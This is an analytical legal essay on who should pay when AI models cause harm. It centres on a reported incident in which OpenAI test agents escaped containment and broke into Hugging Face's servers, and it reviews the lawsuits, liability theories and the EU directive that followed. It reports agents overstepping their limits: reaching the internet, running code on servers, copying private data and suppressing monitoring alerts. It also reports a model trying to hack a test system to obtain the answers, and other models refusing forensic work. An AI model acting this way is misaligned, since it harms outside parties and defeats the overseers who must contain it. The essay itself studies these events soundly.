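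OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym tests but advised that there was no need to halt them. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' login details and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. These dates matter more than anything that happened inside Hugging Face when deciding whether OpenAI was careless. Halting the tests in June would have delayed the company's work, but it might have prevented the whole intrusion.

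Accounts of the attack's size differ mostly because they measure different things. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to the early hours of 9 July, the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July and the end to 13 July. The campaign therefore lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports a "six-day period", which fits if the count begins on 8 July, when the agents regained internet access.

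The same article reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two did. Hugging Face first reported more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, which it rounds to 17,600. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

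The known damage was modest. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace login details, bring in forensic specialists and keep staff working around the clock. Other developers' safeguards added to the work. When staff asked Anthropic's models to analyze the attack records, the models refused much of the job, and Hugging Face switched to an open-weight Chinese model.

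OpenAI also had to pay for its own investigation. It had searched more than 7 billion log entries by early August, and Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) estimated the computing bill at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on which chips the company used. Hugging Face's chief executive also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence across the platform's community. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to this by late July, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. The request was for future precautions and was much larger than any plausible estimate of what the break-in had cost Hugging Face.

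This is a very strong case for charging a developer. OpenAI chose the tests, weakened the safeguards and ran the computers, and nobody outside the company could have known what was coming. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face and the other services where the agents broke into accounts. But Hugging Face could also have done more. The agents got in through flaws in its platform, and it later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. Under the joint-care model, both companies should still take precautions.

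### The two lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter computer systems without authorisation, and is not seeking damages. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

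LASST relies on a part of the anti-hacking law that applies to someone who enters a system knowingly and without permission, and OpenAI can respond that nobody told the agents to attack anyone. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, limits that defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

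The section stops a developer from blaming its agent, but it does not establish that anyone at the company knew what the agent was doing. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The alert of 27 June is likely to matter here, because staff looked at the agents' activity and let the tests continue. LASST may have more trouble with the section's reference to harm "to the plaintiff". OpenAI could argue that the legislature meant the company whose servers the agents entered, not a group that spent its time responding to the news.

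LASST's unfairness claim comes closest to addressing who should pay. OpenAI and other technology leaders had published a letter urging organisations to treat cyber defence as an immediate priority. LASST alluded to the letter in arguing that OpenAI was "externalizing the harms" of its own unsafe decisions, and that this was an unfair business practice. On this view, a company should not advise others to spend more on defence while adding to the threats they face.

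California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it disclosed only 27 such incidents publicly.

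The office argues that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves against "AI companies' unsafe experiments". This claim covers precautions as well as losses, but it concerns only experiments, so it does not imply that developers should pay for other people's defences against criminals. In practice, defences against experiments are hard to separate from defences against criminals. The monitoring that caught OpenAI's agents would also catch a human intruder, and Hugging Face would need it even if OpenAI had never run a test. The extra spending that targets could fairly blame on escaped agents may be quite small, at least while escapes remain much rarer than ordinary attacks.

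California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing for its investigation. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer who had relied on a misleading promise. The state is also asking for restitution, any profits from the violations, and an order making OpenAI change its practices. The order would probably affect the company's behaviour more than the penalties would.

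Civil penalties go to the government, so they would not compensate Hugging Face. This has some economic merit because, as Shavell observed, injurers and victims both have a reason to limit the harm when injurers pay the state and victims bear their own losses. But this works only if the payment matches the harm, and the penalty is $2,500 per violation whether an agent copied a test answer or shut down a hospital.

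OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both suits are at an early stage, and the claims about what OpenAI knew are allegations. Pusateri's reply may eventually help OpenAI's critics. If every major lab has the same problem, the industry's usual level of care may not be enough to contain agents, which is the main premise of the argument for strict liability.

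### Dynamite, tigers and AI models

American courts already impose strict liability for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under strict liability, even careful defendants pay for the harm they cause. Abnormally dangerous activities are uncommon and remain risky to others whatever precautions people take. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes treating the development of the most advanced AI models as one of these activities.

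Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence law requires too little of developers. Suppose OpenAI puts a new model through all the standard safety training and testing, and someone then gets around the safeguards and uses it to run an enormous internet scam. In his view, OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The victims would have to identify an established precaution that the company had failed to take, and there might not be one. Like Shavell, Weil points out that courts seldom ask whether a defendant should have engaged in the risky activity at all.

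Weil regards that omitted question as the important one for AI models. Nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow every accepted practice and still release something dangerous. Sometimes it should wait until the practices improve. A regulator would struggle to judge when, because the developer has the expertise and inside knowledge. Having to pay for any harm would give the developer a reason to use that knowledge. This is close to Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, which places the loss on whoever can best weigh the danger against the cost of avoiding it.

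Weil also addresses catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. Once a loss would bankrupt the developer, a loss ten times larger would cost it nothing extra. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after small accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system has trouble recruiting volunteers for a risky drug trial and manipulates people into joining. He argues that the developer should compensate the injured volunteers and also pay for the larger danger that the system's behaviour revealed.

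How much this can achieve depends on the number of near misses. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most M for any one accident, and n near misses happen for every catastrophe. If the courts spread the cost of a catastrophe of size H evenly over the near misses, each one carries a charge of H/n. The developer can pay this only if H/n is no more than M, so the largest catastrophe the system can cover is

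H = nM

If M were $10 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, a thousand near misses per catastrophe would cover a loss of $10 trillion, but ten would cover only $100 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, society may need a backstop such as official approval before release.

OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", so the intrusion seems to be the kind of event Weil has in mind. Compensation for five datasets and the clean-up would be trivial for OpenAI, although agents with the same abilities might have disrupted a hospital. But LASST is not asking for damages, so its suit gives a court no occasion to add punitive ones. A court would also need to estimate how likely the worse outcome had been, and Weil concedes that researchers don't yet have good methods for this. And his proposal would require a change in the law, because American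 courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, written two weeks after the intrusion, Porcaro (2026) argues that the risk of cyberattacks alone justifies strict liability. Models are getting better at exploiting software flaws and their safeguards will always be imperfect, so some danger to other people's systems remains whatever precautions a company takes. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it "jointly and severally" liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. Strict liability would mean that judges and juries did not have to master the latest research to decide what reasonable care required, and that AI companies could no longer pass their costs to the public.

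Porcaro would charge the host, which is not always the developer. When OpenAI tests its own model on its own computers, it is both host and user. But when a gang runs an open-weight model on rented processors, the host is the company that rents them out. That company can at least close the gang's account, though the gang's work could look like any other customer's.

Porcaro admits that courts might not accept his argument, because they have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical injury and property damage, and most losses from cyberattacks are financial. A court could extend the doctrine, perhaps starting with an attack that physically hurt someone, but he thinks state legislatures could act more easily. The requirement that the activity be uncommon is easier to meet for developers than for users, because millions of people use AI models but only a handful of companies build the most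 powerful ones.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave similar advice to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, at a hearing chaired by Josh Hawley, who was planning his own liability bill. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm thought that state accident law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already hold AI companies to account in civil courts. He praised the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, for adapting to new situations. He was less hopeful about criminal law, because hacking statutes can require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with human offenders in mind. He still encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable. This is compatible with his praise for the common law, since judges might take many years to extend strict liability to financial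 losses, and might never do so.

The Hugging Face intrusion, however, only weakly supports strict liability, which changes the outcome only when a developer was careful and harm followed anyway. OpenAI had an alert in June, a crash in July and a choice about whether to resume testing, and California's complaint is that the company failed to take obvious precautions. If California is right, negligence would be enough to make OpenAI pay. Porcaro's case would be stronger if agents had escaped from a well-sealed and closely watched test. He mentions that a model tried to break into the testing systems of the UK's AI Security Institute to get the answers to an impossible exercise. That suggests the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI, but an attempt does not show that good containment fails.

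### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan gives the fullest defence of negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. He wants developers to be liable for carelessness and would make carelessness easier to prove. But he thinks strict liability neglects the benefits that a risky activity brings to people who do not pay for it.

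The choice between strict liability and negligence could determine whether a developer releases a model that benefits society. In a hypothetical case, a developer expects to make $30 million a year by releasing a model that finds software flaws. Its customers would gain $10 million a year more than they pay, and the people whose records they hold would gain another $40 million because thieves would steal fewer records. Even with reasonable safeguards, criminals would use the model to do $50 million of damage a year, leaving society with a net gain of $30 million. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that damage and would lose $20 million a year, so it would not release the model. It would go ahead under negligence, because it would owe nothing for misuse that reasonable safeguards could not stop.

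Weil responds to the complaint that strict liability would hold back innovation by arguing that customers will pay higher prices for anything worth having. If a model's benefits exceed its dangers, developers and customers should be willing to continue at about the same pace, and if the dangers are greater, society should want a delay. This argument addresses only part of the example. Even if the developer could raise its prices enough to collect the customers' extra $10 million, it would still lose $10 million a year, because the other $40 million goes to people who have never heard of the developer and whom it cannot charge for their added safety.

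Negligence leads to the opposite mistake when the outside benefits are small. If the people whose records are at stake gained $5 million instead of $40 million, the release would leave society $5 million a year worse off, but the developer would still go ahead because it would make its $30 million. A court could in principle hold that releasing the model was itself careless, but if Weil is right about the questions courts ask, it would consider only whether the safeguards were adequate. Under negligence, a careful developer therefore does not pay for misuse, however much or little the public gains from the model.

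Nobody has good figures for the outside benefits of AI models, so we don't know which mistake would be more common. The benefits could well be large, since the ability that helps criminals exploit flaws also helps defenders find them. But a hospital that loses $1 million in an attack is no better off because other people's records are safer. If the public gains from a model, that seems a reason for the public to contribute to the cost, perhaps by subsidising the developer while leaving it liable. Weil agrees that developers will spend too little on safety research even if they have to pay for all the harm they do, and he supports subsidies and prizes for it.

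The argument is much weaker when an agent escapes from a test. Testing benefits the public by showing which safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI could have had the same results without the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that had to pay for every escape might run fewer tests, or it might contain them better. If it were also liable for what its models did after release, it would have a strong reason to keep testing. Strict liability is easier to defend for escapes than for misuse, where a developer often cannot stop criminals without also hindering honest users.

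Ramakrishnan would also bring negligence law closer to strict liability. He wants courts to allow claims for economic or emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. He also proposes a malfunction rule. If a model does something much like a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

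Hacking a stranger's servers would surely qualify as a malfunction. Under the malfunction rule, Hugging Face could have sued for its clean-up costs without first proving how OpenAI should have monitored its agents. That would remove some of the difficulty that led Porcaro to prefer strict liability. OpenAI could still argue to the jury that it had taken reasonable care, which would be irrelevant under strict liability. The rule would help victims less when a criminal misuses a model, because a model that finds a software flaw on request may be working as intended. The victim would then have to show that the developer's safeguards fell short.

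### Whether liability discourages investigation

Ramakrishnan's other objection applies to liability in general. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating their models' dangers and disclosing what they find. Society depends heavily on developers for this information because outsiders cannot easily get it. He therefore calls liability without regulation "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

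The suits against OpenAI show how the problem could arise. LASST quoted the company's own description of its tests. California cited OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyer might reasonably conclude that the company should not write such reports. Developers also have a lot of discretion over what counts as an incident. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents, and a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to classify as many of them as harmless as it can.

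OpenAI published a detailed account, including the missed alert in June. It also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an analysis, and they produced 91 pages. But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, which matter most to a claim of negligence. OpenAI's account is also not a good test of whether developers volunteer bad news, because Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

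Companies may be more willing to look for dangers and record them under strict liability than under negligence. Under negligence, an internal memo warning that agents could escape helps to prove that the company knew of the danger and did too little. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove this, so the memo matters less, and the company has a reason to look for dangers because it will have to pay for the harm they cause. It still has a reason to hide an attack that nobody has traced to it.

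Weil's punitive damages would probably make concealment more tempting, because the charge for a near miss would grow with the danger an investigation revealed. His system also depends on near misses being discovered. If developers hid two-thirds of them, the largest catastrophe the system could cover would also shrink by two-thirds. OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of the losses of control it acknowledged to California, though many of those may have harmed nobody outside the company.

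One answer is to make reporting compulsory and punish concealment more heavily than the incident. Ramakrishnan goes further and wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks properly. Such checks would also help victims who sue. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it had already notified the police and had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, but still did not know whose model had attacked it.

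## Treating an unsafe model as a defective product

A developer that sells access to a model may also have to pay under products liability, the law that makes manufacturers compensate people hurt by defective goods. The victim doesn't need to have bought the product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this rule to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early car case after which injured drivers and even pedestrians could sue a manufacturer they had no contract with. A hacked company, like the pedestrian, can be hurt by a product without having a contract with its maker. Sharkey also favors the law's focus on the product because outsiders can seldom see how a developer works.

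### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a hairline fracture that makes a Coca-Cola bottle explode. The maker is strictly liable for it, even if its factory was careful. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit has it. A failure to warn means not warning users about a danger they would not notice themselves.

Most complaints about missing safeguards would allege a design defect, because every customer gets the same model. But if a developer builds a filter that blocks requests for working attack code, and a configuration error leaves it off for some accounts, a victim could argue that the product those accounts received had a manufacturing defect. If a court agreed, the developer would face a stricter rule than a rival that had never built a filter.

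Warnings would do less good, because a criminal already knows he is committing a crime and his target never sees them. Sharkey points out that manufacturers must also keep testing after a sale and warn of dangers they discover. A developer that learned criminals were using its model against a particular program could usefully warn the program's maker, although courts would probably have to extend the duty to warn to cover someone who had never used the model.

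Courts have two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if an ordinary consumer would consider it unreasonably dangerous. This test works well for exploding bottles but poorly for hacking, because the consumer is the hacker and the model did what he wanted. Honest customers may expect a model to refuse criminals, but few know which refusals are technically possible.

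Most courts now use some form of the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's benefits against its dangers. The strictest version comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law published in 1998. It requires the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger while keeping the product's useful features. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this version, but whether a safer design was available matters under the other versions too.

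### The risk-utility test and the Hand rule

The risk-utility test is close to the Hand rule, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Ramakrishnan quotes California's standard jury instruction, which lists the gravity of the potential harm, its likelihood, the feasibility of a safer design at the time, the cost of that design, and its disadvantages. In Hand's formula, gravity is L, likelihood is P, and the design's cost and disadvantages together make up B.

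For a missing safeguard, the comparison looks like this. Let C be the yearly cost of running the safeguard and D the value of the honest work it would block. Let H₀ be the yearly harm from criminal use of the model without the safeguard, and H₁ the harm with it. The design is defective if

C + D < H₀ − H₁

Suppose the criminal who broke into the hospital-billing company used a hosted model whose developer had no filter for attack code. In this invented example, a filter would cost $10 million a year to run and would block $30 million of honest security work. Criminals using the model do $200 million of damage a year, and the filter would prevent 30% of it, or $60 million. The design is defective because the filter's total cost, $40 million, is less than the damage it would prevent.

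If most of the criminals could switch to an open-weight model, the filter might prevent only 15% of the damage, or $30 million. The same design would then pass the test, because the filter would cost more than it saved. To break even, the filter would have to prevent 20% of the damage. Expert witnesses would therefore argue about both what the filter can detect and what attackers do after a refusal.

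The test differs from negligence mainly in who has to prove what. Under negligence, the billing company would have to prove that the developer was careless. Under this test in California, the company would instead have to prove that the developer supplied the product, that the company suffered harm and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. The developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Shifting that burden to the developer helps victims, because the developer has most of the evidence about what a filter would block and what it would cost.

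### Proving that the safeguard would have helped

The billing company must first show which model the criminal used. With a hosted model, the developer may have records of his requests, and a court can order the developer to produce them. The billing company must then connect the break-in to the missing filter, which could be the hardest part of the case.

In civil cases, a victim normally has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. The filter in the example would have prevented 30% of the damage. If it would also have stopped about 30% of the attacks, a victim with no other evidence could show only a 30% chance that it would have stopped the attack on them. Every such victim could therefore lose, even if a jury found the model defective. If developers expected that, they would have no reason to spend $40 million on a filter that would save others $60 million.

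Records of the particular attack might show that the criminal had little skill, asked repeatedly for code that the filter would have blocked, and had failed with other models. A company with such records would have a much stronger case than one that could show only that filters work in general.

Courts also sometimes relax the rule. Ramakrishnan's main example is *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 decision by Judge Guido Calabresi, who had earlier proposed the cheapest-cost-avoider test. Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly lenient when a model may have enabled an attack on critical infrastructure and there is strong evidence that the developer was careless.

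Courts could instead award each victim 30% of its loss. The developer would then pay $60 million, exactly the harm the filter would have prevented. American courts seldom award damages this way outside medical cases.

### Whether a model is a product

Products liability traditionally covers goods and leaves services to negligence law. A hosted model is like a service in that the customer never takes possession of it, but like a good in that millions of customers use the same one.

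The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that software was not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the claim go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the main holding, that the app is a product when the claim concerns defects in its design, but not when the claim concerns ideas or expressions in the app.

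The judge also kept Google in the case. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she thought the allegations supported the theory that Google had "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. Google strongly disagreed. If courts accept the theory, a model's developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component when another company builds the product.

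*Garcia* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The judge decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, and one trial court's ruling does not bind others. National Law Review notes that she later refused permission for an early appeal, and Scenarica's *The Warning Label* reports that the case settled afterwards, before an appeal court could consider it.

Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 decision by a Missouri appeal court that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a federal court in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a California state court refused to treat the platforms themselves as products. The state court thought of a product as static and observed that each user experiences a platform differently, but it allowed negligence claims. SCOCAblog's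 *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, so victims can sometimes win a case about design without calling anything a product.

AI companies still dispute whether products liability applies to chatbots. In a suit over another suicide, Google argued that products liability is unsuited to a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI told a Florida court that ChatGPT is not a product. Ramakrishnan considers the question unsettled.

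Sharkey would have courts ask whether the reasons for products liability apply to an AI system, instead of whether the system is tangible. Products liability law developed around mass production, which lets one bad design hurt many people and lets the maker spread the cost over many customers. By this test, ChatGPT looks like a product because everyone gets the same underlying system, while a model fine-tuned on one law firm's documents looks more like a service.

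A claim over a missing filter fits *Garcia* fairly well, since the missing filter is a feature of the system, not an idea it expressed. The claim would be harder to win if the model had only explained a flaw that was already public. The developer could then argue that the company was really suing over information, and could add a free-speech defence. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the social media addiction cases foreshadow for AI tort litigation* describes a ruling against Meta that rejected such a defence because the harm came from the platform's design, not its content.

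### Foreseeable misuse and the attacker's crime

A manufacturer has to allow for misuse it can reasonably foresee. Developers would struggle to argue that they could not foresee hacking, because they test their models for it, forbid it in their terms of service and publish reports about criminals who tried to use the models for it.

Sharkey finds support in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the Supreme Court held that the makers of bare-metal turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. She infers that a developer may be liable for what others do with its model if it had reason to expect their actions. The decision was narrower than that, because it concerned equipment that needed the added parts to work, and a model doesn't need criminal users to work.

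Even if the crime was foreseeable, the developer can argue that the attacker's choice broke the chain of causation. Courts have often been receptive to this argument. After a bomber used fertilizer to blow up a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, victims sued the manufacturer and lost. The court reasoned that the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect, and that the manufacturer could not have foreseen its use in a bomb.

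Other authorities support the victim's case. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent precisely because it made that crime likely. Ramakrishnan also cites a 2008 Florida decision that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and use for murder. A hosted model is in some ways closer to the anthrax than to the fertilizer, because the developer keeps control of it and can watch for signs of misuse. But the developer's business is to give strangers access, and nearly all of them are honest.

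Three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University may be an early sign of how courts will treat a crime committed with a chatbot's help. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Askins, 2026) calls ChatGPT a product that "actively assisted and encouraged" the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

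Both arguments would be weaker in a typical hacking case. A criminal who has a model map a named company's network and write code to break into it has revealed much of his plan, and the code is a working tool as well as information. But a security tester hired by that company might send identical requests.

### When the loss is only money

A hacked company that overcame all these objections could still recover very little. American products liability covers harm to people and property. Negligence law has a similar limit, the economic-loss rule. Under this rule, someone who carelessly causes a stranger financial loss usually owes nothing unless the loss results from injury to the stranger or damage to the stranger's property.

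The classic case is *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, so a company that had hired the ship could not use it during the repairs. The Supreme Court held that the dry dock owed that company nothing, because the propeller belonged to someone else.

Most of the billing company's losses, such as lost income and the cost of the investigation, are financial. The company would have a better claim if the attacker had physically ruined its servers, because the lost income would then follow from property damage. Encryption is harder to classify because the machines still work and the files still exist, but nobody can read them. American courts have disagreed about whether lost or corrupted data counts as damaged property.

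Other victims are in a worse position. If an attack wrecked a carmaker's machines, the carmaker could claim for them and for the lost production. Its suppliers, like the company that hired the ship, could not claim for lost orders because none of their own property was damaged. Suppliers bore a large part of the Jaguar Land Rover loss, so the rule would exclude much of the harm that the attacked company has least reason to prevent. A patient injured because a hospital's systems were down could sue for the injury, though the hospital might be unable to recover its own lost revenue.

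One justification for the rule is that businesses can divide financial risks by contract. This works for a developer and its customers. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball extends the idea, imagining AI systems that negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The contracts could include compensation for outsiders in exchange for protecting developers from lawsuits. But a criminal won't agree to compensate his victim, and the victim has no say in the terms.

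Ramakrishnan shows that the rule gives odd results when a model behaves like a criminal. If a famous stock trader carelessly lets his parrot escape, and a stranger loses money by following its market tips, the trader owes the stranger nothing. Under existing law, a developer whose model defrauds people likewise owes the victims nothing. His proposed exception for models that behave like human wrongdoers would change that. He would not extend it to everyone who enables a fraud, since a programmer who teaches a teenager to code should not normally be liable for the teenager's scams.

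The exception would clearly cover an agent that broke into the billing company by itself, but it might not cover a model that helped a criminal. The model's help would resemble an accomplice's if the criminal had announced his purpose. But if he had pretended to be testing his own employer's defences, a human who gave the same help would probably have committed no crime. The exception would also be part of negligence law, so the billing company would not need to show that the model was a defective product.

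### Models that nobody sold

Products liability applies to those who sell or otherwise commercially distribute a product. Ramakrishnan's strongest objection is that a developer can do several of the most dangerous things with a model without selling or commercially distributing it. It may protect a server so badly that a thief steals the model's parameters, or give a copy to an outside tester without checking who works there. The developer could be negligent in both cases, but it has not put a product on the market.

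Internal use raises the same problem. OpenAI was running its own tests when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would have struggled to bring a product liability claim, however bad the safeguards were. In November 2026, four non-profit groups used a law on business practices to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over escaped agents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

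Whether an open-weight model has been distributed commercially may depend on why the developer released it. A company that gives away a model to increase demand for its other products has arguably distributed it commercially, while one that publishes a model for research almost certainly has not, even though the danger to a hacked company is the same in both cases.

Courts could stretch products liability to cover free releases. But products liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, so Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who put the model into a small free app could become liable for a defect that only the developer could have found. Courts would then have to make an exception for hobbyists, and each exception would make the law less predictable.

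He also thinks strict liability could encourage open-weight release. Victims will often be unable to prove that an attacker used a particular downloaded model, whereas a hosted service can keep records. A developer that expects to pay for every proven harm therefore has a reason to release the weights, so that harm is harder to trace to its model. Negligence law discourages this because a jury can treat the decision to release the weights as careless. The risk-utility test might also discourage it if courts counted the method of release as part of the design, but it is uncertain whether they would.

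Sharkey's case for treating AI as a product leaves the objection about scope largely unanswered. Sharkey explains why a mass-market model should count as a product, but not why a model that never left the laboratory should count as distributed. Ramakrishnan accepts that these gaps do not justify excluding AI from products liability altogether, but they do mean that negligence has to remain available alongside it.

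### Procedures and bystanders

Even when a developer has sold access to a model, the developer's mistake may lie outside the design. Suppose an automated filter flags a suspicious account and the employee who should review it does nothing. The filter worked, so a jury that asked only whether a safer design was possible might find nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan thinks it is better to ask whether the developer took enough care throughout the process of building, testing, releasing and monitoring the model.

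It can also be hard to decide what counts as the product. He imagines a separate monitoring model that watches all of a developer's other models and misses an attack on critical infrastructure. Customers never use the monitor, and it never communicates with the models they do use. A court would have to decide whether the monitor is part of the product the developer sold, which is a strange question because the victim suffers the same harm either way.

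Supporters of products liability reply that jurors can still hear evidence about procedure. Ramakrishnan quotes Sharkey's point that a developer's choices, from cleaning training data to testing the model, could support a products claim. He agrees but worries about what jurors will focus on. Many states also let a victim claim negligence, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. In a case about a Chevrolet Blazer, a California court held that General Motors could not be negligent in designing a car whose design was not defective. If a court applied that reasoning too broadly, the billing company could lose a good negligence claim over an ignored alert because the jury found no defect in the filter.

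His remaining objection is that products liability developed to protect consumers, while most people at risk from hacking are bystanders. Carmakers have tended to favour passengers' safety over pedestrians', and a developer has a similar reason to favour paying customers who dislike refusals. This is a serious problem for the consumer-expectations test, as the fertilizer case shows, but less so for the risk-utility test, which can count harm to anyone. Ramakrishnan still fears that judges' ideas about consumers will influence the risk-utility test too. He suggests that courts could ask what safety people in general may legitimately expect, and notes that European law already comes close to this.

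Products liability has one advantage over negligence when a hosted model lacked a feasible automated filter, at least in states that make the developer justify its design. Negligence is more useful for cases involving stolen models, internal tests or human mistakes in monitoring. Neither claim gives a hacked company an easy way around the economic-loss rule.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still considering. Its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive, so there may be disputes about which directive covers hosted models that developers update every few weeks.

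The new directive expressly covers software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Hyperdimensional reports that the European rules do not apply to AI systems, apparently because the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The directive excludes free and open-source software if its supplier is not engaged in commercial activity, so the motive for an open-weight release matters in Europe too. The directive may cover more internal use than American law does, since it applies to some products that a business in the EU uses without first selling them.

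Liability is strict, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Such a presumption could help a victim who cannot show exactly what a missing filter would have blocked.

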